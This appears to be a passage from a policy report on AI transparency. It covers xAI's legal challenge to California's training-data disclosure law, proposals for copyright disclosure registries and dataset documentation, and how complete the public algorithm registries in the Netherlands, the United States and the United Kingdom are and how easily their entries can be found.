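Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its main arguments are that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

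On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which a government can regulate with a weaker justification than it needs for political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

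xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. The state replies that it requires only factual information about a product, which helps people compare systems and judge their likely biases, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the state, took California's side in a brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products deserve a relaxed standard. Another brief, from researchers and two AI policy groups, argued that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions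 that inflate a model's scores, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. The duty to publish remains in force, and the constitutional questions are still open. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine other American disclosure laws, including some already in force.

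At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That question is difficult for both sides. xAI has published a summary that lists broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material. If that summary satisfies the law, xAI has complied without revealing any obvious secret. If it doesn't, California has to explain how much more detail "high-level" requires, and the more detail it demands, the stronger xAI's argument about secrets becomes.

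### Filing with a central office

In the United States, the main proposals for a central file would have the Copyright Office keep it. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in the House of Representatives in 2024, would have required developers to notify the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, at least 30 days before releasing a system. The notice would have included a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted works in the training data and a link to the dataset if it was public. The office would have published the notices in an online database, and the minimum penalty for not filing was $5,000.

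Schiff, by then a senator, and his Republican colleague John Curtis revived the idea in February 2026 with the CLEAR Act. Like the earlier proposal, the bill would require developers to notify the Register before releasing a model. They would also have to file notices for models already available. The bill provides for a public database and civil penalties.

A central database would make the summaries easy to find, but it would not by itself make them more detailed. The 2024 bill's wording was nearly the same as that of Article 53(1)(d), under which companies have published very little. The Copyright Office would also have trouble checking a notice, because its records cover only the small share of works whose owners registered them. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photograph, so most works have no registration number for a developer to cite.

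Proposals in Europe would have rights holders, rather than developers, do the filing. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, companies may mine text and data that they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved the right. Rights holders do this in many ways, for example in a website's terms or in robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Under the proposals, they would record their reservations in a single registry, which developers would have to consult before training. The European Parliament called for such a registry at the EU Intellectual Property Office in a non-binding resolution of March 2026.

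A registry of this kind could cover a work wherever it appears online, instead of covering a web address. A robots.txt file protects a photograph only on the photographer's own site, whereas a registry could store a digital fingerprint of the image and help developers recognise copies elsewhere. However, owners would have to register their works. A large publisher could register its whole catalogue automatically, but the baker would have to know that the registry existed. International copyright law also forbids states from making protection depend on formalities, so the registry could only supplement other ways of opting out. It would also show only what developers should have left out, so owners would still need some form of disclosure to find out whether developers complied.

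### Catalogues of reusable datasets

Researchers began documenting datasets well before legislators took an interest. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what people should use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. A dataset card is a shorter datasheet on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. It includes a description and labels for the dataset's licence, language and size.

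Creators tend to fill in much more of this documentation for datasets that people use. In a 2024 study, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on risks and limitations had the least text. A few popular datasets account for most downloads, so the gaps matter less than the average suggests, although a popular dataset often contains several obscure ones.

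The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. On popular hosting sites, over 70% had no licence label, and more than half of the labels present were wrong, often because they were more permissive than the creator had intended. The auditors found many of the missing licences in the original papers and project pages. The licence information had got lost as people copied and repackaged the data.

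A correct licence label may still mislead users about the terms set by the data's original sources. In a later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, published in December 2024, the group found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences. Yet over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that prohibited commercial use. In the recipe example, the research group's licence for its release of web pages would be permissive.

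Permissions also change after a dataset is complete. In a July 2024 study, the same group tracked 14,000 web domains used in common training datasets. Within a year, many sites had shut out AI crawlers. The new restrictions covered about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. A catalogue therefore has to record both the date and the terms of collection.

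Croissant, a metadata format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in March 2024, lets software read such records. A Croissant file describes a dataset in a standard vocabulary that search engines already use for web pages. It lists the files with their checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed), describes how their records are arranged, and names the creator and the licence. A program can then find the dataset, load it and read its licence without custom code. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large hosting sites, generate Croissant files automatically. Since 2025, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has required one for every new dataset submitted to its datasets track.

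These changes deal mainly with missing documentation. Automatic generation does not correct errors, because the software copies whatever licence the uploader chose, and a program may be less likely than a careful person to catch a mistaken label. It also does not cover data that AI companies collect for themselves and never share. Orr points out that outsiders do not know how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI prioritise the pages they crawl, although research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. A full list of the pages collected would not explain those choices.

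### Itemised lists or summaries

Rights holders want to know which works a company used so that they can prove their case in court. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that, under the EU rules, they still have to show that their content was in the training data and that this infringed their rights. A summary that mentions "publicly available internet data" does not help them show either. An itemised list would help, and would also let them ask for payment without going to court. The European Parliament's resolution of March 2026 supported itemised lists for this reason.

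Developers argue that such lists are impracticable, would expose trade secrets and would invite lawsuits. Listing owners is impracticable, because no company can identify everyone with a claim to part of a trillion-word dataset. But a crawler needs a page's address to fetch it, so a company that kept ordinary records could list the addresses and let owners recognise their own.

The argument about trade secrets is stronger. xAI argued in the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source, such as an obscure archive that improved a model's reasoning, but less convincing for big news sites and forums, which any competitor would think of. Much of the commercial value probably lies in how a company filters its data and in the proportions in which it mixes sources. Neither the EU nor California requires companies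 to disclose those proportions.

Fear of lawsuits explains much of the vagueness in the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources at issue in current litigation appeared in the summaries it read. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary gave no information about the domains the company had scraped. This fear is a poor reason for a weaker law in the EU, where one stated purpose of the summary is to help people enforce their rights.

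A lookup service would meet most of the objections on both sides. A website's owner would prove that she controls the site, for instance by placing a code on one of its pages, and the developer would tell her whether it had trained on the site and when it had collected the pages. The developer would not have to give its rivals a list of the sites it used. The Commission's recommendation that providers answer such requests comes close to this, and making it mandatory would be a smaller step than requiring a full public list. The service would miss copies of her work on other people's sites, which only a search of the training data could find.

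With any of these methods, owners depend on the developer's honesty and record-keeping. By September 2026, Meta had identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as AI training material in a California copyright case. The judge told its lawyer that this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If a federal court has trouble getting a complete list, a regulator that does not check individual works is unlikely to get one from a form. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, first introduced in 2024, would instead let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work obtain a subpoena for its training records. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it could prove otherwise, so poor records would disadvantage the developer rather than the owner.

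## How much is missing from existing registries

Readers of AI registries can count the entries, but usually nobody knows how many systems should be listed. The judge who doubted Meta's list of nine magazine issues likewise had no complete list to compare it with.

A registry's coverage is the share of systems it should list that it actually lists. Its field completeness is the share of required fields in existing entries that contain usable information. If a ministry should register ten systems but registers only four, and gives usable information in 15 of the 20 required fields for each, its coverage is 40% and its field completeness is 75%. A complete entry can still be inaccurate, for example if it says that an official reviews every decision when officials approve them without reading them.

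Anyone can measure field completeness by reading the registry. To check accuracy, someone has to examine the system or talk to the staff who use it. Coverage is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires information from outside the registry. Coverage matters most to people who look for a system and find nothing, because they cannot tell whether the system doesn't exist or nobody registered it.

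### Estimating the number of missing systems

The formula for coverage is short:

Coverage = entries for systems in scope ÷ all systems in scope

A registry's coverage is the share of systems requiring registration that it lists. Counting the listed systems takes some cleaning, since a registry may contain duplicates, retired systems and systems that nobody had to register. Counting all the systems that should be listed is harder, because an organisation's own inventory leaves out those it has overlooked and those it has decided are out of scope.

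An independent register, which researchers or campaigners compile from outside sources, offers a way to estimate the total. The method is called capture and recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share of it carries the mark. Here the official registry is the first catch and the independent register the second:

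Estimated total = (list one × list two) ÷ systems on both lists

A hypothetical official registry lists 120 systems. Campaigners independently find 80 systems through press reports, tenders and freedom of information requests, and 48 of them are also in the registry. The registry therefore includes 60% of the systems the campaigners found. If it includes the same share of all systems, the total is 120 ÷ 0.6, or 200.

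The calculation assumes that a system on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is rarely true, because officials remember a well-known system when they fill in the registry and journalists have already written about it. Suppose the country actually has 480 systems, most of them obscure:

| | Existing systems | Official registry | Independent register | On both lists |
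|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 80 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Obscure | 400 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 480 | 120 | 80 | 48 |

The two lists and their overlap are the same size as before, so the formula still gives 200 systems and a coverage of 60%, but true coverage is 25%. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answers, 80 and 400, but a researcher would first have to sort the systems by how well known they are. The estimate for obscure systems would also depend on three matches. With two matches it would be 600, and with four, 300.

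If campaigners deliberately look for systems that the government has left out, the overlap between their list and the registry will be too small and the estimated total too high. The same happens if they fail to recognise one system under two names, which is one reason to give every system a permanent identifier. If both lists favour well-known systems, the estimated total will be too low and the registry will look more complete than it is.

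### The Netherlands: many entries, low coverage

The Dutch Algorithm Register opened with 109 descriptions from 14 organisations, according to ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study of the registry's users for the interior ministry. By 5 June 2026 it had 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations, according to the register's *Dashboard* (2026). Maastricht, Dordrecht and Deventer were affiliated but had published no descriptions. The small municipality of Asten had published 13, more than twice as many as the city of Eindhoven. This difference probably reflects how much work each has put into its entries more than how many algorithms it uses.

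Open State's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) gives the lowest estimate of coverage, with less than 2% of "impactful" algorithms listed in the registry. The government uses these algorithms to deal directly with residents, for instance to decide on a benefit or a parking fine. Open State, a foundation that campaigns for open government, based its calculation on an estimate from the developers of a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. They estimated that a public organisation has ten impactful algorithms on average, with about five in a small municipality, 20 in a large one and 20 to 30 in some executive agencies. Across 1,600 organisations, that average gives a total of 16,000. In December 2024 the registry had 610 entries, and organisations had labelled 286 of them impactful, which is 1.8% of 16,000.

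The average of ten is an expert guess, so the 2% is very rough. The conclusion that most impactful algorithms were missing is much better supported. If 286 entries had been half of the total, the 1,600 organisations would have had fewer than 600 impactful algorithms between them, or about one for every three organisations. The tax administration alone later counted 84. Even if all 1,450 entries in June 2026 described impactful algorithms, they would be only 9% of Open State's estimated total.

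The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) also arrived at 5%, using a different method. The court asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems, then checked the registry for them, much as the capture and recapture method compares two lists. The organisations named 433 systems, of which 22 were in the registry, according to the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024).

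That figure makes coverage look worse than it was, because many of the 433 systems did not have to be registered. Only 120 were in use. Another 167 were trials still under way, and 141 had ended. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the registry covered 18% of the AI systems in use. But the total of 433 may be too low, because the court relied on what organisations reported and did not check whether their lists were complete. One organisation said in an interview that software increasingly contains AI, so there is a real chance of buying it without knowing. The survey also left out algorithms with fixed rules, such as the one behind DUO's passport alerts.

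Some ministries have since counted their own algorithms, which gives a more reliable total for part of the government. In June 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën, the finance ministry, reported that the tax administration had dealt with 39 of its 84 impactful algorithms, publishing 35 descriptions because it had combined some of them. A month later the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) reported that organisations in its own field and in asylum and migration had published three high-risk systems and 11 impactful algorithms, and had another seven systems and 11 algorithms still to publish.

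| Estimate | In the registry | Total used | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open State, December 2024 | 286 impactful algorithms | 16,000, estimated for all public organisations | 2% |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, October 2024 | 22 AI systems | 433, including trials and ended projects | 5% |
| Justice, asylum and migration, July 2025 | 14 high-risk systems and impactful algorithms | 32 that the organisations had identified | 44% |
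| Tax administration, June 2025 | 35 descriptions for 39 algorithms | 84 that it had identified | 42% or 46% |

The ministries' percentages are higher partly because their totals contain only the algorithms they know about and consider in scope. These totals can also shrink, which raises the percentage. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, the social affairs ministry, reported that one of its agencies had 16 impactful algorithms, down from 25 in the previous year's letter, partly because a service had ended. The end of a service is a good reason to lower a total, but deciding that nine algorithms were not impactful after all would raise the percentage just as much.

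The Court of Audit saw a similar problem with high-risk systems. Organisations classified only 30 of the 287 AI systems they were using or trying out as high-risk under EU rules, and the court pointed out that a lower rating spares them strict requirements. Three organisations had placed their fingerprint-comparison systems in three different classes. The systems may have had different purposes, which would justify different ratings, but any estimate of the share of high-risk systems that are registered depends on whether organisations classify them correctly.

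### Empty fields in the first Dutch entries

*Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (Janssen, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, found that organisations had left 54.86% of all fields blank in the register's first year. Utrecht left 83% of its fields blank, the most of any organisation. The fields for the provider and for a description of the human rights assessment were blank in 98% of entries.

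Janssen's figures for correctness look even worse, with only 8.55% of entries passing the test for a correct web address. The percentages in the thesis fit a total of 117 entries, which would mean that 13 had a web address and ten of those were correct. If so, the low score comes mostly from counting blank fields as errors. A well-formed address is also weak evidence that the rest of an entry is true. The thesis has one clear example of an untrue answer, in which an organisation said that its algorithm did not use the national population register and then explained in the next field that it did.

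Users noticed the gaps too. ICTU interviewed 50 people in May and June 2023, including regulators, researchers and civil servants, and the improvement they most wanted was fewer empty or badly completed fields. Some knew that an organisation had carried out a data protection assessment that its entry did not mention, which made them doubt the rest of the registry. They suggested standard answers such as "not relevant", "not done" and "we are working on this". These would help because a field can be blank for a legitimate reason. For example, an organisation that built its own software may have seen no reason to name a provider.

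The interior ministry has since tightened its rules on blank fields, so Janssen's percentages are out of date. The ministry has also removed the appeal procedure field that was on the 2023 form. Removing a field that organisations leave blank raises the share of fields that are filled in, but readers learn less.

### The United States: a longer list with gaps in the riskiest entries

US federal agencies have a legal duty to keep inventories, but the early ones were poor. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the inventories of 23 civilian agencies for the 2022 financial year. Three agencies reported no AI, and the other 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of those 20 gave comprehensive information on every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some did not state whether a use was planned or already running,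 and two listed software that they later decided was not AI.

GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security responded by sending its 2023 inventory, in which GAO still found gaps. GAO did not estimate how many uses were missing altogether, so its figure of 15 out of 20 reflects the quality of entries rather than coverage.

Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the increase from 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop put it at nearly 70%. Both used the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024. Government Executive started from 1,757 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put the increase at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The Brookings report also gives 351 riskier uses as 16.5% of the 2024 inventory, which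 implies the same total. The 1,757 figure probably comes from an earlier version of the 2024 list, before some agencies had sent in or corrected theirs.

Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government used, partly because NASA's new reporting of research projects inflated both. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the totals of NASA and the Department of Energy had dropped in 2024 after a clarification of what counted as research and development, even as the total for the 11 agencies it studied rose from 571 to 1,110. The number of agencies taking part also grew, from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025 by Brookings' count. This probably improved coverage, but nobody can say by how much without an estimate of the uses that agencies did not report. Brookings notes that the inventories leave out any AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's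 cost-cutting team.

The most worrying gap is in the entries for high-impact uses, where agencies have to describe their safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on how the agency was managing risks. This figure includes entries with only one missing answer. An agency may also have tested a system thoroughly without reporting it, but a reader can't tell that agency from one that ran no tests.

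Information can also disappear between years. Sorelle Friedler, the former White House adviser, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its risk management in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She thought the department might still be taking the same care, but the missing detail made her much less confident that it was. The department accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses in Government Executive's count, more than any other agency, so its reporting choices strongly affect the government-wide figure.

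Brookings matched uses by agency and name across the two years and found 32 that agencies had considered risky in 2024 but no longer labelled high-impact in 2025. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the 32 included software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. Agencies justified more than half of the changes by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. These uses are still in the inventory, so coverage is unchanged. But agencies no longer have to fill in the extra fields for them, so an entry with those fields missing can count as complete once the label is dropped.

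### The United Kingdom: a mandate and an outside list

British public bodies published very few records while the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary. The government began phasing in a mandate in March 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them new in the previous 12 months, which leaves six from the first two and a half years. There were 125 records by the time *Designing transparency for government AI* came out in 2026.

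The government reported that it had met its target of registering every known tool in its departments by the end of 2025. The target covered only the tools on a list that departments had drawn up themselves and frozen that March. The list left out any tools the departments had overlooked and all the tools of the public bodies attached to them, which carry out much of the work that affects individuals. One of these bodies, the driving standards agency, has published a record for a tool that decides which garages to inspect first, but others could have unregistered tools without affecting whether the government met its target.

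In February 2023 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched a register called Tracking Automated Government. It listed more than 40 tools, which the charity had found largely through freedom of information requests and published reports. One was a Home Office tool that sorts planned marriages by the risk that they are shams, for which the government had published no ATRS record at the time. More than a year later, the government's own repository still had only about six records.

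Independent registers are better at proving that particular systems are missing than at counting all missing systems. Campaigners find the tools that have already attracted a complaint, a lawsuit or press attention, and a department can refuse a request for information about the rest. The two British lists also differ in scope. The charity looked for automated decisions about people, while the official repository includes the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer. This difference would reduce the overlap between the lists and so inflate a capture-recapture estimate of the number of missing systems. To use the formula properly, a researcher would first have to remove from each list the systems that could not have been on the other.

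### Why registries stay incomplete

An organisation that leaves a system out of a registry usually faces no consequences. Even in the US, where the law requires agencies to keep inventories, GAO can recommend that an agency correct its list but cannot force the agency to do so. An official who is short of time therefore has good reason to put off an entry that may attract awkward questions.

The Dutch state secretary for defence, Tuinman, told parliament in 2025 that the armed forces valued the country's algorithm registry but that operational effectiveness currently mattered more. The housing minister, Keijzer, wrote that the necessary IT staff were scarce and also had to modernise old systems. Keijzer aimed to register all impactful algorithms by the end of 2026. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, has found that smaller organisations more often lag behind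 because they have few people to both use and manage new technology. If so, coverage is likely to be lowest in small organisations, and an estimate of coverage based on large ministries will be too high for government as a whole.

Responsibility is often unclear as well. Open State reported that public organisations look to one another for leadership on transparency, and that they lack knowledge of their own algorithms and control over them. The team that uses a tool may assume that the IT department will register it, while the IT department may know the software but not which decisions depend on it. After a reorganisation, staff may forget that an entry exists.

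Bought software can also be harder to document. In the Court of Audit's survey, outside suppliers had provided 29% of the AI systems that Dutch organisations were using or trying out. In the US, according to Brookings, contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully operational uses for which agencies gave this information, but agencies gave no development details for most uses in the inventory. A supplier may refuse to explain how its product works, claiming that this is a trade secret. The organisation then has to leave fields blank or repeat the supplier's sales material, unless its contract gives it a right to the information.

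Entries also go out of date when a city retrains a model, gives it new data or stops using it without updating the description. A registry may then list a retired system as active and omit its replacement, so the registry looks more complete than it is. Registries should keep entries for retired systems but label them as retired, because someone may still want to contest a decision made while the system was in use. Agencies labelled about 9% of the uses in the US inventory for 2025 as retired.

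The Algorithm Register shows the date of the last change beside every entry, but this helps only a little. An organisation may have corrected a telephone number on that date without reading the rest, and an old date may simply mean that the system has not changed. The date on which someone last confirmed the whole entry would be more useful. In the United States, agencies must update their inventories at least once a year, and the White House budget office only encourages more frequent updates, so a tool that an agency starts using just after the deadline can run for almost a year before the public hears of it. The 2025 inventories were also late because a 43-day government shutdown pushed the deadline from December to the end of January.

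### Deadlines, duties and audits

Of the remedies governments have tried, a firm instruction from central government seems to work best for coverage. Britain went from six records in two and a half years to 53 in the next 12 months after it made registration mandatory for departments. But a central team also asked each organisation to map its tools, helped publish the records, and simplified the template in May 2025. The British figures are therefore not evidence of what a legal duty would achieve without such a team.

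Dutch ministries instead promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The registry grew by 272 descriptions between July and December 2025, but by only 135 in the following five months. This seems more likely to be because pressure eased than because ministries had finished the most urgent entries, since many impactful algorithms were still waiting to be registered. Some targets were also modest. The Ministry of Economic Affairs wanted each of its organisations to publish at least one impactful algorithm by the end of 2025, if it had any.

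Parliament complained in a 2023 motion that the registry was not binding and that many algorithms were missing (Tweede Kamer, 2023). In January 2025 members asked the government to consider making registration a legal duty. Eddie van Marum, the state secretary for digitalisation, replied that September in a letter from the interior ministry that such a duty was not appropriate for the time being (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). He pointed to the registry's growth from 675 to 1,000 algorithms since January and to the ministries' promises. He also expected public bodies to take registration more seriously once the government's guidance on algorithms became standards that auditors could check. Boards would then answer to their elected councils for the results, and regulators would supervise.

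Van Marum's letter undermines this conclusion in one respect. He wrote that complete and correct registration depends entirely on solid supervision, but most of the supervision he described did not yet exist. The auditable standards were still being developed, and the government's own audit service had not started testing the registry's quality and completeness. An auditor can check whether an organisation follows its own procedures, but without a duty to register, the auditor has no breach to report when a system is missing. The Dutch registry is the only one available for most impactful algorithms with fixed rules, and these would still be left out under the best argument for waiting, which is that the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to register high-risk systems anyway.

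In a letter of November 2025, the Ministerie van BZK (2025) wrote that organisations must be able to justify why an algorithm falls under an exception. This would help an auditor who asks about each algorithm on an organisation's internal list that is missing from the registry. The public would benefit more if organisations also published how many algorithms they had exempted and on what grounds, because outsiders could then work out a total for each organisation and see how it changed from year to year.

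US experience suggests that penalties need similar checks. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the minimum risk practices to high-impact uses, and FedScoop found that several changed their inventories around that time. Some added detail, as the deadline was meant to encourage, while others removed the high-impact label. Each removal may have been justified, but an auditor who checks only the entries still labeled high-impact will miss these cases.

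## Making a registry searchable without leaving things out

Even in a complete registry, readers have to find the right entry among hundreds or thousands. Changes that make entries easier to find often make them less informative. If officials pick a system's purpose from a fixed list, anyone can filter the registry by purpose and compare ministries, but a check on benefit claims and a check on parked cars may both be listed as "enforcement". Letting officials use their own words makes that difference clear, but they may describe similar purposes as "fraud", "irregularities" or "compliance", and a search for one of these words misses entries that use the others.

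Adding systems to a registry raises coverage, but it also gives readers more entries to look through and officials more entries to write and update. If the officials get no extra time, the quality of the entries is likely to fall.

### A simple illustration

The chance that an affected person finds usable information is roughly the product of three shares:

Chance = coverage × field completeness × chance that a search returns the entry

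In a hypothetical registry, organisations have registered 60% of their systems and usefully filled in half of the required fields, and a search returns the right entry nine times out of ten. About 27 of every 100 affected people who search will find what they need (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27). A perfect search engine would raise this only to 30. Filling in 60% of the fields would raise it to 32, because a gain of ten percentage points helps most where the share is lowest.

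Now suppose the government raises coverage to 80% without hiring anyone. Officials are rushed and give useful answers in only 40% of the fields, and only 80% of searches now succeed because the longer list has more similar entries. The chance that an affected person finds useful information is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.26. The registry lists a third more systems, but affected people are slightly worse off. A researcher who only wants to count systems would still prefer the longer list.

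The formula treats the three shares as independent, but well-known systems are probably more likely to be listed and to have better entries, so people affected by obscure systems will do worse than the average. The formula also leaves out accuracy and detail, which several design choices in the table affect.

| Design choice | Likely to raise | Likely to lower |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing organisations to register more systems | Coverage | Field completeness and search success, if staff get no extra time |
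| Requiring more fields | Detail in a full entry | Coverage and field completeness |
| Fixed options instead of free text | Field completeness and search success | Detail |
| One central database | Search success | Timeliness, if local pages change first |
| Permanent identifiers | Search success across several years | Nothing much |
| Ready-made text from suppliers | Coverage and field completeness | Accuracy about local use |
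| Extra fields for risky systems only | Coverage and field completeness | Detail on risky systems that officials classify as harmless |

### How the Dutch registry changed its search

The team behind the Dutch Algorithm Register improved its search in small steps, according to the register's *Release notes* (2024). In November 2023 the team installed a search engine that recognises misspellings, abbreviations and synonyms. Two months later, visitors could combine search terms with filters.

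In March 2024 the team dealt with two faults in searches for an organisation's name. The results sometimes left out some of the organisation's own entries, and they included other organisations' entries that happened to mention the name. The team made the results complete and added suggestions below the search bar so that visitors could pick the organisation they meant. The missing results were the more serious fault, because a visitor who doesn't find an entry may conclude that her city doesn't use such a system, while an irrelevant entry takes only a few seconds to skip. Since January 2024, organisations have been able to explain on the site why they do not publish, which helps visitors make sense of an empty result.

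Other changes made entries easier to write. Suppliers initially provided nine templates, mainly for products that many municipalities use, such as software that removes personal details from documents. Starting from a template saves a municipality time, and its entry uses the same terms as its neighbours' entries for the same product. But if it publishes the supplier's text unchanged, readers learn what the product does but not how the municipality's staff use it.

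The registry has offered automatic English translations since December 2023 and Frisian ones since April 2024, with a warning that the Frisian text may contain errors. At first the filters did not work in English, and the English download had Dutch labels. Fixed options are easier to translate than free text, because someone can check the translation of each option once and reuse it in every entry. This matters more for the EU database, because the EU has 24 official languages.

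### One central file or many local pages

US agencies must post a machine-readable file of their AI uses on their websites, at an address ending in "/ai", and send the data to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB merges the files and, since the 2024 inventory, has published the result on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) also includes a data dictionary for the file. FedScoop reported that this made it easier to compare agencies whose own lists had often differed in form.

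Agencies began to post their 2025 lists in January 2026, but the merged file came out only in April, around the time several agencies were changing their own lists. Readers need the merged file to compare agencies, but anyone looking up a single system should also check the agency's page. Software could keep the merged file current by collecting the agencies' files every night, since OMB already prescribes their address and fields.

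Local copies also protect against changes to a central site. AI.gov, the federal government's AI website, used to gather agencies' inventories, but according to Brookings it now offers executive actions, fact sheets and articles instead.

The EU chose a central database for most high-risk systems. Article 71 of the AI Act calls for public information that is "easily navigable and machine-readable" (European Commission online version), and the preamble adds that the database should offer keyword search (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Keyword search will be more useful if it covers attachments as well as the form's own fields. Otherwise, a search for "error rate" will miss the instructions for use, where an error rate is most likely to appear.

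### Identifiers that survive a new name

A permanent identifier lets readers follow a system after its owner renames it or rewrites its description. OMB's guidance includes an identifier field and forbids agencies to reuse a retired system's identifier, but it also lets them delete the identifier column from the files they publish. The merged files for 2023 and 2024 also lack identifiers, and FedScoop found that some agencies do not maintain them.

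Brookings had to match uses by name, so it could link just over 1,000 of the roughly 2,130 uses in the 2024 inventory to an entry for 2025. Its figures imply that it matched 207 of the 351 uses that agencies had considered risky in 2024. The other 144 may have ended, changed their names or dropped out of the inventory for another reason. Agencies have to list a use as retired for only one year, so its absence from a later file is hard to interpret.

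Identifiers take very little work to add and do not make entries less detailed, but the registry needs a rule for when a changed system counts as a new one. A retrained model that does the same task could keep its identifier and get a new version number, while a fraud model that a city extends from housing benefit to child benefit probably needs a separate entry.

Earlier versions of an entry matter to anyone contesting an old decision, because the current version may describe a different model. The Dutch registry stores a draft each time an editor saves an entry, so editors can restore earlier text. Visitors can use a web archive of the site that is updated daily, but they have to know which date to look for. A list of dated versions on each entry's page would be simpler.

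### Categories that agencies use differently

Fixed categories make entries comparable only if everyone fills them in and does so consistently. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent version of the US file for 2025, lists 12 topic areas that together contain 2,865 of the 3,611 uses. About a fifth of the uses may therefore have no topic, and a reader who filters by topic would miss them. The four stages of development account for 3,273 uses, so a filter for systems in operation may also miss some. The topics have also changed, which makes it difficult to compare years. The most common topic in 2024 was "mission enabling", which is broad enough to cover many different kinds of use.

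A simple text search for "high-impact" can mislead because it also returns the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but decided were not.

Offices also interpret the same options differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact if the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked such uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. The two agencies' counts of high-impact uses therefore depend on how each agency reads the rule as well as on what software it uses.

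AI Analytics had to sort agencies' differing answers about safeguards into a few common values, but it kept the original wording in its data. Someone hoping to appeal learns more from "Appeal Precluded by Law" than from "no". A registry could offer both by asking for a fixed option and one sentence of explanation. Readers could filter by the option and use the sentence to check whether it fits.

### A separate list for common software

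US agencies can report routine commercial software on a separate, very short form. The US International Trade Commission used this form in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) and found no uses that required individual entries. For each common use, the table shows whether the agency has it, the product's name and a range for the number of users. For example, 1 to 100 people at the agency use Microsoft 365 Copilot to prioritise and categorise incoming emails.

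The separate list keeps hundreds of nearly identical entries for meeting transcripts and draft emails out of the main inventory, and it saves officials a lot of writing. But it also removes context, so a reader cannot tell whether the trade commission's software sorts messages between colleagues or complaints from companies, which might wait longer if the software ranks them low.

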